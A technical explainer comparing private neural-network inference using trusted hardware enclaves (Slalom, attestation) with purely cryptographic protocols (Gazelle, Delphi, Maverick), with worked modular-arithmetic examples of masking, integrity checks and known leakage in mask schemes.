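# Private neural network inference with trusted hardware compared with cryptography alone

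## Who hides what from whom, and with which tools

Private neural network inference means running a trained model on a new input without showing the input to whoever runs the model, or the model to whoever supplies the input. The input may be a medical scan, a contract or a question to a chatbot. The model has an architecture, the order and size of its mathematical operations, and weights, the numbers set by training that these operations combine with the input. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, explains that a computer normally needs both the input and the model in readable form. Whoever controls the computer can therefore copy them.

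Private inference can run inside a protected part of a chip, or it can rely on cryptography without trusting any chip, so that the machines handle only encrypted numbers or random-looking fragments of numbers. Research on one approach often leaves out the other. *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference* (Mann, Weinert and colleagues) surveys the cryptographic work and excludes protected hardware because it needs special equipment. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) sets aside cryptographic methods as impractical for large language models and measures only protected hardware.

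### Three parties and three arrangements

The client owns the input and wants the answer, the model owner owns the weights, and the host operates the machines that run inference. One organisation can fill two of these roles, and what needs hiding depends on which two.

In arrangement A, the model owner also hosts the model, like a company that runs a chatbot on its own servers. The client wants to hide the input from the company, but the company will not send the client a copy of the model to run at home because the weights are its property. Most cryptographic research addresses this case. *Cerium* (2025), a system for inference on encrypted data, has a typical threat model. The user encrypts a query, and the server computes on the ciphertext using plaintext weights. The user trusts neither the server's hardware nor its software.

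In arrangement B the model owner rents machines, usually from a cloud provider, and both the input and the weights need protection from the host. According to *Security Model*, the language-model company Cohere's documentation for one of its hosted products, the infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory unless special hardware prevents it. Chrapek and colleagues also count cluster administrators and other customers on the same machine as threats. A recent example of arrangement B is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the service behind some of the AI features on Apple devices. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes its extension to Google's cloud, where protected processors and GPUs are meant to keep user data private. Arrangement B can also contain the problem of arrangement A, because a client who cannot check what the model owner's software does with the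 input must still trust the model owner, even if the input is hidden from the host.

In arrangement C the customer is both client and host. The model runs on the customer's own hardware, which may be a laptop or a company's data centre, so the input never leaves, but the model owner wants to hide the weights from the customer. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) calls such a model "white-box accessible" because its user can inspect the weights directly instead of inferring them from the model's answers. For data centres, NVIDIA, the GPU maker, publishes a reference design in which the weights arrive encrypted and a key service releases the key only after checking the hardware and software. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI use its technology to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. Google Cloud offers its Gemini models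 in customers' data centres on a similar basis. Weights are harder to protect on consumer devices, because mature GPU protection is largely confined to recent NVIDIA server hardware. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) notes this limit and therefore assumes that the device's owner can observe everything the GPU holds.

### What needs protecting, and from what kind of adversary

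*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018), which splits inference between protected hardware and an ordinary GPU, defines three properties that apply to every method. Input privacy means that the server learns nothing about the client's input. Model privacy depends on whose model it is. If the server owns the weights, the client learns no more about them than the answer reveals. If the client supplied the model, the server learns nothing about it beyond details such as its approximate size. Integrity means that the probability of the client accepting a wrong answer instead of aborting stays below a small number t.

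Privacy does not guarantee integrity, because a server that cannot read a query can still run it through a smaller, cheaper model and return the result. The Confidential Computing Consortium notes in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) that homomorphic encryption protects the data but cannot by itself show that the server performed the right operations. *Cerium* accordingly places a server that returns false results outside its threat model.

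Some information leaks under all of these definitions. Input length, the number of words generated and the identity of the model can often be inferred from the size of the messages. Protocols in which client and server exchange data after every layer also show the client the number and types of layers, although the weights stay hidden. With enough queries, a client may be able to use the answers to reconstruct a model's parameters (model extraction) or find out whether a particular record was in the training data (membership inference). Mann and colleagues treat this as inherent in selling access to a model, whatever protocol is used. A provider can limit the number of queries or the detail in each answer, but most work on private inference does not address the problem.

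Cryptographers classify adversaries by behaviour. A semi-honest adversary, also called honest-but-curious, follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it receives. A malicious adversary may deviate from the protocol in any way, for example by sending malformed messages that cause the other party to reveal a secret. Most cryptographic inference systems defend only against semi-honest parties, because defending against malicious ones takes more computation and communication. The MUSE system assumes a semi-honest server and a malicious client, on the grounds that clients are more numerous, less regulated and less well defended than service providers. Protocols with several servers also assume that the servers do not collude.

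Hardware specialists classify adversaries by position. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, distinguishes another tenant on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access to the server, and the chip's manufacturer or one of its suppliers. These categories do not match the cryptographer's categories. For example, a cryptographer would call an administrator who reads memory but changes nothing semi-honest, while ANSSI would treat the same administrator as a serious attacker.

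### What a network computes

A neural network is a sequence of layers, each of which turns a list of numbers into another list. Linear layers do most of the arithmetic. In the simplest case, each output is a weighted sum, y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, so the layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights W and adds constants. The convolutions in image classifiers are also matrix products. Non-linear steps come between the linear layers. The most common one in older networks is ReLU(y) = max(0, y), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Softmax, another non-linear step, turns a list of scores into positive numbers that sum to one. Transformers, the networks behind language models, add a complication because their attention step multiplies two matrices that both depend on the input.

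Private inference relies heavily on the division between linear and non-linear layers. For a linear layer, W(x + r) = Wx + Wr, so one party can compute on an input x disguised by adding r, and another can remove the disguise by subtracting Wr. No such rule holds for ReLU. For example, ReLU(5 − 8) is 0, while ReLU(5) + ReLU(−8) is 5. Linear layers also take most of the computation on ordinary machines. Tramèr and Boneh found that non-linear steps took about 1.5% of the computation when they ran VGG16, an image classifier, on a single processor thread. In cryptographic protocols, non-linear steps tend to take a larger share, because a comparison such as the one inside ReLU needs many small encrypted steps or much traffic between the parties.

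### Whole numbers on a clock

Neural networks normally calculate with decimals, which are hard to hide by adding random numbers. If someone masks a positive value by adding a random number between 0 and 100, and the sum is 130, the value must be at least 30. Arithmetic modulo a prime p prevents this leak. It keeps only the remainder after division by p, so adding a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to p − 1 makes every result equally likely, whatever the hidden value. Masking would also work modulo a power of two, but Slalom's check of the GPU's results relies on every nonzero number having an inverse, which a prime modulus guarantees.

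The decimals must therefore become whole numbers. Tramèr and Boneh's fixed-point method converts a value x to round(2⁸ · x), so an input of 0.7 becomes 179 and a weight of 0.3 becomes 77. Their product, 13,783, contains the scaling factor twice, so the program divides by 2⁸ and rounds to 54, which represents about 0.211 instead of the exact 0.21. This rescaling is not linear. Slalom does it in the protected hardware, while a protocol without such hardware needs an extra cryptographic step.

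The prime must exceed every value that occurs in the calculation, or a large sum wraps round and becomes a small, wrong one. It must also be small enough for the hardware to represent exactly, so Tramèr and Boneh chose p = 2²⁴ − 3, or 16,777,213. The number format they used on the GPU represents whole numbers exactly only up to about that size. Accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point on the trained networks they tested. A model that runs entirely inside protected hardware doesn't need the prime and can keep its usual number formats.

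### The tools

An enclave, or trusted execution environment (TEE), is a part of a processor designed to keep the machine's operator from reading or altering its memory and code. The processor keeps the enclave's data encrypted in main memory, decrypts it only while the protected program works on it, and encrypts the result before it leaves the processor. Some designs, such as Intel's SGX, protect a single program. Others, such as Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so developers don't have to rewrite their software, but there is more code to trust. Confidential GPUs have a similar protected mode.

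Attestation lets a user check that a remote enclave is genuine before relying on it. The hardware produces a report containing a fingerprint (a hash) of the running code and details of the processor, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The user traces the signature back to the manufacturer's public key, then compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The report can also include a key for encrypting later messages. For example, once a phone has matched the fingerprint to an approved inference program, it encrypts its prompt with that key so that only the enclave can read it. In arrangement C, the model owner instead checks the customer's machine before releasing the key to the weights.

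A one-time mask is a random number added to a private value and never used again. Modulo p = 101, a private value of 7 plus a mask of 98 gives 105, which wraps round to 4. Someone who sees only the 4 learns nothing about the private value, because every possible value has exactly one mask that would produce 4. If the same mask also hides a 2, the observer sees 4 and 100 and can subtract them to get 5 modulo 101, the difference between the two private values. Practical systems use a pseudorandom generator to stretch a short secret key into a long run of masks, so their security depends on nobody being able to tell the generator's output from true randomness.

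Additive secret sharing splits a value into random-looking parts that sum to it and gives each part to a different party. For example, working modulo 101, 7 can be split into 60 and 48. Each party can multiply its share by a public number, say 3, without communicating, and the results, 79 and 43, add up to 21. Multiplying two shared values requires communication, but Beaver triples (precomputed shares of random numbers a, b and their product) keep it small. Sometimes a dealer, a party trusted to prepare such values in advance, distributes the triples. Protocols built from such techniques are called multiparty computation (MPC), or 2PC and 3PC for two and three parties.

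Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted data. A client encrypts 7, a server multiplies the ciphertext by its weight 3 without decrypting it, and the client decrypts the result to get 21. Schemes that support only addition or only multiplication are fairly easy to build, but Craig Gentry published the first scheme that supports both, and hence any computation, in 2009. The ciphertexts contain a little random noise, which grows with every operation and eventually makes decryption fail. A slow procedure called bootstrapping resets the noise. If the number of operations is small and fixed in advance, a designer can choose parameters that tolerate the noise and skip bootstrapping.

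Oblivious transfer lets a receiver pick one of a sender's two messages, while the sender does not learn which one and the receiver learns nothing about the other. The two parties can use this to multiply private values. Suppose a model owner has the weight 3 and the client has the secret bit 1. The owner picks a random number, 5, and offers the messages 5 and 8. The client takes the 8 and the owner keeps −5, and these are shares of the product because they sum to 3 × 1. If the bit were 0, the client would take the 5, and the shares would sum to 0.

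Garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao introduced in the 1980s, let two parties compute any function that they can write as a circuit of logic gates. One party encrypts the table of every gate. The other obtains the keys for its own input bits by oblivious transfer and works through the circuit, seeing only keys that look random. If the client and model owner hold the shares 60 and 48, a garbled circuit can add them modulo 101, apply ReLU and return new shares of the result, 7, without revealing it to either party. The number of messages does not grow with the circuit, but the amount of data does. A standard construction sends 256 bits for every AND gate at the usual 128-bit security level.

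These tools are mostly decades older than their use on neural networks. Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, describe MPC as a theoretical curiosity in the 1980s that later became a means of building real systems. Cryptographic work on inference starts with CryptoNets in 2016, in which the client sent one encrypted input and received one encrypted answer. The network used squaring in place of ReLU because homomorphic encryption supports only addition and multiplication. SecureML, in 2017, had the client split its input between two servers that must not collude. MiniONN, the same year, needed only the client and the model owner, who exchanged messages layer by layer. SecureML and MiniONN also did part of the work in an offline phase, before the input is known, and the rest in an online phase, after it arrives. This speeds up the answer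 when there is idle time between queries, but helps little when new clients keep arriving with inputs ready. Gazelle and Delphi adopted MiniONN's two-party, layer-by-layer form.

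## How Slalom and Delphi use the same precomputed mask

Gazelle, Slalom and Delphi all process a network one layer at a time. In Gazelle, the server multiplies encrypted numbers by its weights while the client waits. In Slalom and Delphi, the parties prepare a random mask and the result of applying the layer to it before the input exists, so the later multiplication uses ordinary unencrypted arithmetic. Although Slalom depends on an enclave and Delphi on cryptography alone, Slalom's GPU and Delphi's server do almost the same calculation.

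A layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show this. Let

W = [[2, 3], [1, −4]] and x = (3, 1).

The first output is 2·3 + 3·1 = 9 and the second is 1·3 − 4·1 = −1, so W·x = (9, −1). All the arithmetic below is modulo 31, with 16 to 30 standing for −15 to −1, so the answer appears as (9, 30) until someone converts it back.

### Gazelle: multiplying under encryption

*GAZELLE* (Juvekar, Vaikuntanathan and Chandrakasan, 2018) uses arrangement A, with an image classifier as the model. Its form of homomorphic encryption packs many numbers into the slots of one ciphertext. The server can add two ciphertexts, multiply each slot by a number it knows, and move the numbers to other slots. It never has to multiply two ciphertexts together, which would be far slower.

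The client encrypts (3, 1) and sends it to the server. The server reads the diagonals of its weight matrix as (2, −4) and (3, 1). It multiplies the encrypted input slot by slot by (2, −4) to get an encryption of (6, −4). It then swaps the two slots of the encrypted input to get an encryption of (1, 3), and multiplies that by (3, 1) to get an encryption of (3, 3). Adding the two products gives an encryption of (9, −1). The server never sees the input or any of the results unencrypted.

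If the server returned this ciphertext unchanged, the client would learn the output of an inner layer, and a client who sent (1, 0) would get the first column of W. The server therefore adds a random vector, say (27, 25), before replying. The client decrypts the reply to get (5, 24), and the server keeps the negative of its random vector, (4, 6). These are additive shares of the answer, since 5 + 4 = 9 and 24 + 6 = 30. The noise in the returned ciphertext could also reveal information about the weights, so Juvekar and colleagues added a short protocol that hides the noise during decryption.

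A garbled circuit then turns these into new shares of the ReLU output. For the next layer, the client encrypts its new share, and the server adds its own share to the ciphertext. Because the client makes a fresh encryption at every layer, noise does not build up from layer to layer and the server never needs bootstrapping.

The weakness is that every homomorphic multiplication has to wait for the input. Juvekar and colleagues made the additions and slot-wise multiplications only 10 to 20 times slower than the same operations on plain numbers, but moving numbers between slots takes much longer. The diagonal method needs 1,023 such moves for a vector of 1,024 numbers. Their improved version needs fewer than 70 if the layer has 128 outputs, and takes about 16 milliseconds, but a convolutional network has many larger layers.

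### Slalom: the mask in an enclave

In Slalom's offline phase, the enclave draws a random mask, r = (7, 11), and computes the unmasking value u = W·r. Here u = (2·7 + 3·11, 7 − 4·11) = (47, −37), or (16, 25) modulo 31.

When the client's input arrives over an encrypted channel, the enclave adds the mask and sends x + r = (10, 12) to the GPU. The GPU multiplies by W and returns (56, −38), which is (25, 24) modulo 31. The enclave subtracts u and gets (9, −1), which is W·x because W·(x + r) − W·r = W·x. Online, the enclave does two additions and two subtractions instead of a matrix multiplication. The GPU receives only (10, 12), which is equally likely for every possible input.

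Tramèr and Boneh used enclaves with only 128 MB of protected memory, so they stored the large unmasking values outside the enclave, encrypted. The mask needs no storage because the enclave can regenerate it from a short secret seed. The unmasking value u must be encrypted because the host knows W. If the host could read u = (16, 25), it could solve W·r = (16, 25) for r and subtract r from the masked input (10, 12) to get the client's input.

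### Delphi: the mask between two parties

Delphi (Mishra et al., 2020) has no enclave, so the client draws r = (7, 11) itself in the offline phase, encrypts it and sends it to the server. The server draws a random vector, s = (4, 6), and uses homomorphic encryption to compute an encryption of W·r − s, much as Gazelle's server computes on the encrypted input. The client decrypts the reply and gets W·r − s = (16 − 4, 25 − 6) = (12, 19).

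In the online phase, the client sends x − r = (−4, −10), which is (27, 21) modulo 31. The server multiplies this by W in ordinary arithmetic, gets (24, 5), and adds s to get (28, 11). Adding the server's (28, 11) to the client's (12, 19) gives (40, 30), which is (9, 30) modulo 31, or (9, −1) again.

Slalom adds the mask where Delphi subtracts it, but the sign makes no difference. If Slalom's enclave sent x − r, its GPU would also return (24, 5), and the enclave would add u = (16, 25) to get the answer. Delphi splits the same sum between the server and the client, and its only new quantity is the vector s. The server holds (24, 5) + s and the client holds (16, 25) − s.

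| | Slalom | Delphi |
|---|---|---|
| Knows W | enclave and GPU | server |
| Knows r | enclave | client |
| Masked input | (10, 12), sent to the GPU | (27, 21), sent to the server |
| Effect of the mask, W·r = (16, 25) | the enclave knows it | neither party knows it; the client holds W·r − s = (12, 19) |
| After the layer | the enclave holds (9, −1) | the server holds (28, 11), the client (12, 19) |

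### Who may know both the weights and the mask

Unmasking requires W·r, which is easy to compute for a party that knows both W and r. Slalom's enclave is allowed to know both, because the client and the model owner trust it with their secrets. It can therefore compute W·r with a plain matrix multiplication and no homomorphic encryption. The enclave also holds x and W·x in the clear.

In Delphi, no party may know both r and W. The server must not learn r, because it will later see x − r and could add r to recover x. The client must not learn W, which belongs to the server. In the offline phase, the server therefore uses homomorphic encryption to multiply W by a mask it cannot read. The vector s hides W·r from the client. Without s, the client could choose the masks (1, 0) and (0, 1) and learn the whole matrix.

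The GPU in Slalom and the server in Delphi both hold W in the clear. This is harmless in Delphi because the server belongs to the model owner. In Slalom, the host can read every weight, which is harmless when the model owner is also the host (arrangement A). In that case, Slalom also keeps the weights from the client. When the model owner rents the machine or ships the model to a customer, Slalom's masks do not protect the weights. Tramèr and Boneh state that they did not try to hide the weights from the untrusted processor.

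The distance between the parties matters almost as much. Slalom's enclave and GPU exchange data at every linear layer, and Tramèr and Boneh report a total of more than 50 MB per inference for VGG16. This much traffic is practical only because the two chips are in the same computer, where the transfer takes milliseconds. A home connection of 100 megabits per second would need at least four seconds. Delphi's client and server are usually at opposite ends of a network, so they send as much as possible ahead of time.

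### Through ReLU to the next layer

Slalom's enclave holds the layer's output, (9, −1), and applies ReLU in ordinary code to get (9, 0). It then adds the next precomputed mask, say (5, 20), and sends the sum, (14, 20), to the GPU for the next layer.

In Delphi, neither party may see (9, −1) or (9, 0), so a garbled circuit does the same steps. The server supplies its share, (28, 11), and the client supplies its share, (12, 19), and the mask it prepared for the next layer, (5, 20). Inside the circuit, the shares add up to (9, 30), ReLU turns this into (9, 0), and subtracting the new mask gives (4, 11). Only the server learns (4, 11), the masked input to the next layer, which it can immediately multiply by the next weight matrix. After the last layer, the server sends its share to the client, which adds it to its own share.

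The client's inputs to the circuit, (12, 19) and (5, 20), do not depend on x. Both parties can therefore prepare the garbled circuit in the offline phase, and the client can fetch the keys for its own input bits at the same stage. Only the keys for the server's share have to wait for the real input. The circuit still has to run online for every ReLU in the network, whereas Slalom's enclave does only a comparison and an addition for each one.

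This scheme requires W to be fixed before the input arrives, because W·r is computed in advance, but in a transformer's attention step both matrices depend on the input. If both are masked, their product contains terms that multiply each mask by the other matrix's data, and these can't be precomputed. One solution is to compute attention entirely on the trusted side. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), a small client uses a large open-source language model on someone else's server by delegating the multiplications by fixed weights and computing attention itself. Tramèr and Boneh note a similar problem in training, where the weights change after every batch and make the precomputed unmasking values useless. The same happens to a stock of masks when a provider updates its model.

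### Checking the GPU's answer

Slalom also checks integrity, using a test that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977. To test whether C = A·B for three n × n matrices, the verifier picks a random vector v and compares C·v with A·(B·v). This takes 3n² multiplications instead of the n³ needed to compute the product in the usual way.

Checking a single layer on a single input is harder, because W·x is a matrix times one vector. A random check vector v gives the test v·y = (v·W)·x, but computing v·W takes as much work as computing W·x, so the test saves nothing, as Merbaum and colleagues point out. Tramèr and Boneh solved this by computing v·W once, before any input arrives, and keeping it secret in the enclave.

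In the example, let v = (5, 2). The enclave computes v·W = (5·2 + 2·1, 5·3 − 2·4) = (12, 7) and stores it. For the input (3, 1), the right-hand side is 12·3 + 7·1 = 43, which is 12 modulo 31. For the correct output (9, −1), the left-hand side is 5·9 − 2·1 = 43, which is also 12 modulo 31. If the GPU had returned (26, 24) instead of (25, 24), the enclave would unmask it to (10, −1), compute a left-hand side of 48, which is 17 modulo 31, and stop because 17 ≠ 12.

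The check can miss some errors. If the GPU shifts the output by (2, −5), the left-hand side changes by 5·2 − 2·5 = 0, so the enclave doesn't detect the error. But v is hidden from the GPU, so the GPU cannot deliberately choose such an error. For any particular error, 31 of the 961 possible check vectors would miss it, which is a chance of 1 in 31. The same argument works in general. If an output is wrong, the check misses the error only if v's entry for that output takes the one value that cancels the rest of the sum, and the prime modulus guarantees that there is only one such value. If the entries of v come from a set S, the chance of missing an error is at most 1/|S|, and k independent checks reduce this bound to 1/|S|ᵏ.

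Tramèr and Boneh drew the entries from about a million values and ran the check twice on each layer, which left about a 1 in 2⁴⁰ (one in a trillion) chance of missing an error in that layer. For a network of 50 layers, they put the host's chance of getting any wrong result accepted at less than 1 in 22 billion. Each check takes one multiplication per input and one per output, so a fully connected layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs needs 8,192 multiplications, compared with 16.8 million for the product itself. The enclave also no longer needs the weights for this step, which cuts its memory use for VGG16 from 550 MB to 36 MB.

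The enclave can reuse v because the GPU never sees it. Tramèr and Boneh proved that the chance of error grows by at most a factor of n after n checks. By that bound, a host that tried to cheat through a million inferences on the 50-layer network would succeed with a probability of at most about 1 in 22,000, and the enclave can draw a new v at any time. Merbaum and colleagues still count the reuse as a weakness, because the secret leaks over repeated queries. In Maverick, the client draws a new check vector every time and makes almost all of its entries zero, so the check takes little compute. Such a vector alone would usually miss an error in a single output, so Maverick applies an error-correcting code to the weights and outputs, which spreads one wrong entry over many positions. The encoded weights are public and anyone can recompute them, so the client has no long-lived secret to protect.

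Delphi has no such check. If its server multiplied by different weights, the two shares would still sum to a plausible vector, so the client could not tell. Delphi assumes that both parties are semi-honest.

### The offline phase moves the work

Computing W·r in the enclave takes as many multiplications as computing W·x there, four in the example. Since each mask serves only one input, the enclave evaluates every linear layer once per query whether it uses Slalom or runs the whole network itself. With Slalom it does this earlier, and must then also mask, unmask and compute the ReLU. Bruhns, Berndt and colleagues conclude in *Slalom at the Carnival* (2024) that Slalom's offline and online phases together take longer than running the whole network in the enclave.

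Tramèr and Boneh report speed-ups of roughly 4 to 11 times for the online phase of private inference. Bruhns and colleagues also found that the published Slalom prototype ran the offline phase outside the enclave, including computing the unmasking values, which a comment in the code describes as "obviously insecure". The online measurements are still valid, because the enclave does the same work wherever u came from, but they don't measure how long the enclave would take to build up its stock.

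The unmasking values also take up storage. VGG16's linear layers produce 13.6 million numbers per inference, and each needs an unmasking value. At four bytes each, these values total about 54 MB for one query and 54 GB for a thousand, and the enclave must be able to load them quickly from memory or disk. If queries arrive faster than the enclave can prepare masks, the stock runs out and clients have to wait.

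If a hospital sends all its scans in the morning, the enclave can prepare masks overnight. In a service that is busy day and night, the enclave spends all its time on W·r instead of W·x and answers no more queries per day than if it ran the model itself. The integrity check on its own does reduce the enclave's total work, because the enclave computes v·W once per model and reuses it for every later query.

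Delphi moves a heavier computation offline than Slalom does. For each linear layer and query, Gazelle's server multiplies the encrypted input by W. Delphi's server instead multiplies an encrypted mask by W offline, then does an additional plaintext multiplication online. Its total work on the linear layers is therefore slightly more than Gazelle's, but the client no longer waits for the homomorphic multiplication, and a GPU can do the plaintext one. According to Bruhns and colleagues, about 60% of Gazelle's running time was already offline, and Delphi moves 99% of the computation there.

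Slalom's enclave chooses its own masks, so it can prepare them before it knows who the clients will be. In Delphi, each client must choose the mask r and keep it secret, so the server cannot prepare for a client until that client connects.

### Cheaper masks

In Slalom, the GPU cannot simply take over the offline work, because it would need access to r to compute W·r. Several groups have looked for masks that the GPU cannot predict but whose effect the enclave can compute with little work.

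Bruhns and colleagues proposed that the GPU openly generate a table of random vectors and multiply each by W. The enclave then secretly picks a random subset of the table, adds up the chosen vectors to get r, and adds up their products to get u. For example, the table might contain (7, 11) with its product (16, 25), and (2, 5) with its product (19, 13). An enclave that picks both gets r = (9, 16) and, modulo 31, u = (4, 7), which equals W·r. The enclave does only additions, and it can use one table for a huge number of masks. Bruhns and colleagues recommend at least 453 vectors in the table, to make it infeasible to work out the chosen subset. They estimate that this makes the offline phase 2.2 to 11 times faster. They calculated this by dividing the GPU's measured speedup over an enclave in matrix multiplication, 1,000 to 5,000 times, by 453, and had no secure Slalom offline phase to measure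 it against.

Merbaum and colleagues showed that these masks can leak linear information about the client's input. For example, if the table has only one entry, (7, 11), every mask is a multiple of it, and the vector (11, −7) cancels them all because 11·7 − 7·11 = 0. The host takes the dot product of the masked input (10, 12) and (11, −7) and gets 110 − 84 = 26. The real input (3, 1) gives the same result, 11·3 − 7·1 = 26, so the host learns an exact equation about the input without learning which mask the enclave used. This happens whenever the table has fewer vectors than the input has numbers, and VGG16's linear layers take more than half a million numbers each on average. Hiding the table from the host does not prevent the leak. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) broke systems that mix their masks from a small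 secret set.

Merbaum and colleagues' own construction uses a public matrix G with more columns than rows. The client draws a secret vector e that is almost entirely zeros and uses r = G·e as the mask. With P = W·G computed once in advance, the client gets the unmasking value as P·e, the sum of a few columns of P. Because G has so many columns, no fixed vector cancels all the masks as (11, −7) does above. The construction is secure under a standard assumption, a variant of learning parity with noise, which implies that G·e looks random to anyone who does not know e. For a square matrix with 16,384 rows, the client's online work took 7.27 milliseconds, including a check of the result, compared with 135.12 milliseconds to multiply by the matrix locally. However, the table P is larger than W, and the client has to read it without showing the host which columns it uses.

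Mask preparation is still a significant part of the client's work, according to Merbaum and colleagues, and their fastest setting prepares masks ahead of time. In that setting, Maverick generated tokens 10 to 12 times faster than MOSAIC, another system that sends masked multiplications to untrusted GPUs. The figure leaves out Maverick's mask preparation, while MOSAIC makes its masks during the request. MOSAIC also hides the model from the GPUs, which Maverick does not. Maverick's privacy mode needs a round trip for each multiplication, so Merbaum and colleagues suggest it for a trusted GPU that passes work to untrusted ones in the same data centre. This is Slalom's arrangement with a faster enclave.

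The enclave can also prepare many masks together. Braverman and Newman (2025), in *Practical Secure Delegated Linear Algebra with Trapdoored Matrices*, use matrices that look random to outsiders but have a hidden structure that lets anyone who knows it multiply by them quickly. If the enclave generates such a matrix M and computes W·M, each column of M can serve as one mask and the matching column of W·M as its unmasking value. Each mask then takes much less computation than a separate matrix multiplication, although the enclave needs room to store the whole batch. *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields* (2026) reports that protocols of this type have small overheads compared with homomorphic encryption and save work at realistic sizes. It studies an especially simple construction, which builds the matrix by repeatedly adding a multiple of one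 row to another. The construction's usefulness depends on whether a small number of these steps makes the matrix look random.

These shortcuts suit Slalom better than Delphi because they need either a party that may know both the mask and the weights, or public weights, as in Maverick. A Delphi client with the tables G and W·G could solve for W, and the server must not choose the mask. Delphi therefore still needs encrypted computation for each new mask, or another cryptographic way to produce shares of W·r.

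## The case for trusted hardware

Delphi needs homomorphic encryption for every new mask because no party may know both the mask and the weights. Trusted hardware removes that condition if the client and the model owner both trust a chip to keep its enclave private. The enclave can then hold the input and the weights together and run the network in ordinary arithmetic. Tramèr and Boneh put the speed advantage over cryptographic protocols at two to three orders of magnitude, and the client also gets assurance that the answer is correct. They made this argument in 2018 for slow desktop enclaves, and it is stronger now that some GPUs have a trusted mode.

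### An enclave on its own

Tramèr and Boneh's baseline puts the whole network inside the enclave. The client checks the attestation, then sends the enclave the input over an encrypted channel. The enclave decrypts the input, runs the network and encrypts the answer, so the host sees only ciphertext. The model owner can send the weights in the same way to hide them from the host too. MLCapsule, formally published in 2021, applies the idea to arrangement C. According to *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026), it runs the provider's model in an isolated environment on the user's device, which keeps the input there and protects the provider's weights.

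Trusted hardware provides integrity with little extra computation. Attestation covers the program, and the program can attach a commitment to its weights, a short value that fixes them without revealing them. Tramèr and Boneh point out that a client needs such a commitment to know that the server used the same model for her as for everyone else. If a host substituted a model that took less computation, the commitment would change. Cryptography can also prove that a network ran correctly, but the proofs take a lot of computation. SafetyNets, which provides such proofs without hiding the input, processed about 13 inputs per second on a four-layer network, while Tramèr and Boneh's enclave processed more than 3,500 per second on the same network.

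In 2018, enclaves were much slower than unprotected hardware. On MobileNet, a compact image classifier, the enclave processed 16 images per second, while a GPU processed 900. Tramèr and Boneh expected enclaves to remain at least ten times less efficient than the best untrusted hardware, and they built Slalom to narrow the gap.

### What Slalom achieved

Tramèr and Boneh tested Slalom on an Intel Core i7-6700, a desktop processor with SGX, and an NVIDIA Titan XP GPU in the same machine. They measured throughput in images classified per second on VGG16, MobileNet and five ResNets (deeper classifiers with 18 to 152 layers). They always compared Slalom with the same enclave running the whole network alone. The enclave ran in a single thread because SGX enclaves cannot create threads.

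With integrity checks but no masks, Slalom ran VGG16 20.3 times faster than the enclave alone and the ResNets 6.6 to 14.4 times faster. Adding masks for privacy reduced the speedups to 10.7 times for VGG16 and 4.4 to 9.0 times for the ResNets. MobileNet ran only 3.6 times faster with checks alone. Tramèr and Boneh also tested a version of MobileNet without the non-linear step between certain pairs of linear layers, which let the enclave check each pair at once. This version ran 6.4 times faster with checks alone and 4.1 times faster with masks too. The lower ends of their reported ranges, 6 to 20 times with checks alone and 4 to 11 times with masks too, therefore come from the modified MobileNet.

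The networks gain different amounts because the time the check takes depends on the number of inputs and outputs, not on the size of the matrix between them. A VGG16 layer does a great deal of arithmetic per output, so the enclave saves a lot of time by handing it over. MobileNet saves less because its designers had already cut that arithmetic to a minimum. Some of VGG16's gain also came from memory, because its weights did not fit in the enclave's 128 MB and the baseline lost time moving data in and out. But most of the gain comes from handing over the arithmetic, since VGG16 still ran up to 19.5 times faster with checks and 8.1 times faster with masks when Tramèr and Boneh repeated the test on the same processor outside enclave mode.

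With masks and checks, Slalom still ran VGG16 at best at about a fifth of the speed of an unprotected GPU, which was more than 50 times faster than the enclave alone. The outsourced multiplications took at most 10% of Slalom's running time. The enclave spent the rest on masking, unmasking and checking, so a faster GPU would hardly have helped.

The results for private inference are weaker evidence than those for integrity. They cover only the online phase, which excludes the work of preparing the masks. The private ResNet runs also lacked properly constructed unmasking values. Tramèr and Boneh state that these runs performed all the required operations, and the timings are plausible because subtracting a wrong number takes as long as subtracting the right one. But the runs could not have classified images correctly, and four of the five ResNets were untrained. Neither problem affects the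 integrity-only results, because they use no masks.

### The thousandfold gap with Gazelle

Tramèr and Boneh set the approaches side by side, with the enclave running the whole network as the unit of speed:

| | Integrity | Input privacy | Weights hidden from host | Weights hidden from client | Relative throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNets | yes | no | no | no | at most 1/200 |
| Gazelle | no | yes, with an offline phase | no | yes | at most 1/1000 |
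| Whole network in the enclave | yes | yes | yes | yes | 1 |
| Whole network on an unprotected GPU | no | no | no | yes | at least 50 |
| Slalom | yes | yes, with an offline phase | no | yes | 4 to 20 |

The Gazelle figure comes from the largest network its developers tested, an eight-layer classifier for small images. Gazelle needed 3.5 seconds and 300 MB of traffic to classify one image. The enclave processed 450 images per second, or 1,575 in the same 3.5 seconds. Slalom's offline phase does not affect this comparison, because the enclave ran the whole network itself and used no masks. But leaving that phase out makes the private part of Slalom's row look better than it should.

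A more serious problem is that the rows rest on different assumptions. Gazelle hides the input even if the host opens the chip or has the manufacturer's help. The enclave's entries hold only if the enclave acts as a trusted third party on the host's machine, as Tramèr and Boneh's proof assumes. If that assumption fails, the host can read the input directly, and Slalom's masks don't help because the enclave sees the input before masking it. Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that the trust model differs, and their table marks which approaches use an enclave, but the throughput column still puts them all on one scale. Gazelle does assume a semi-honest server, so its client has to trust the server to compute honestly.

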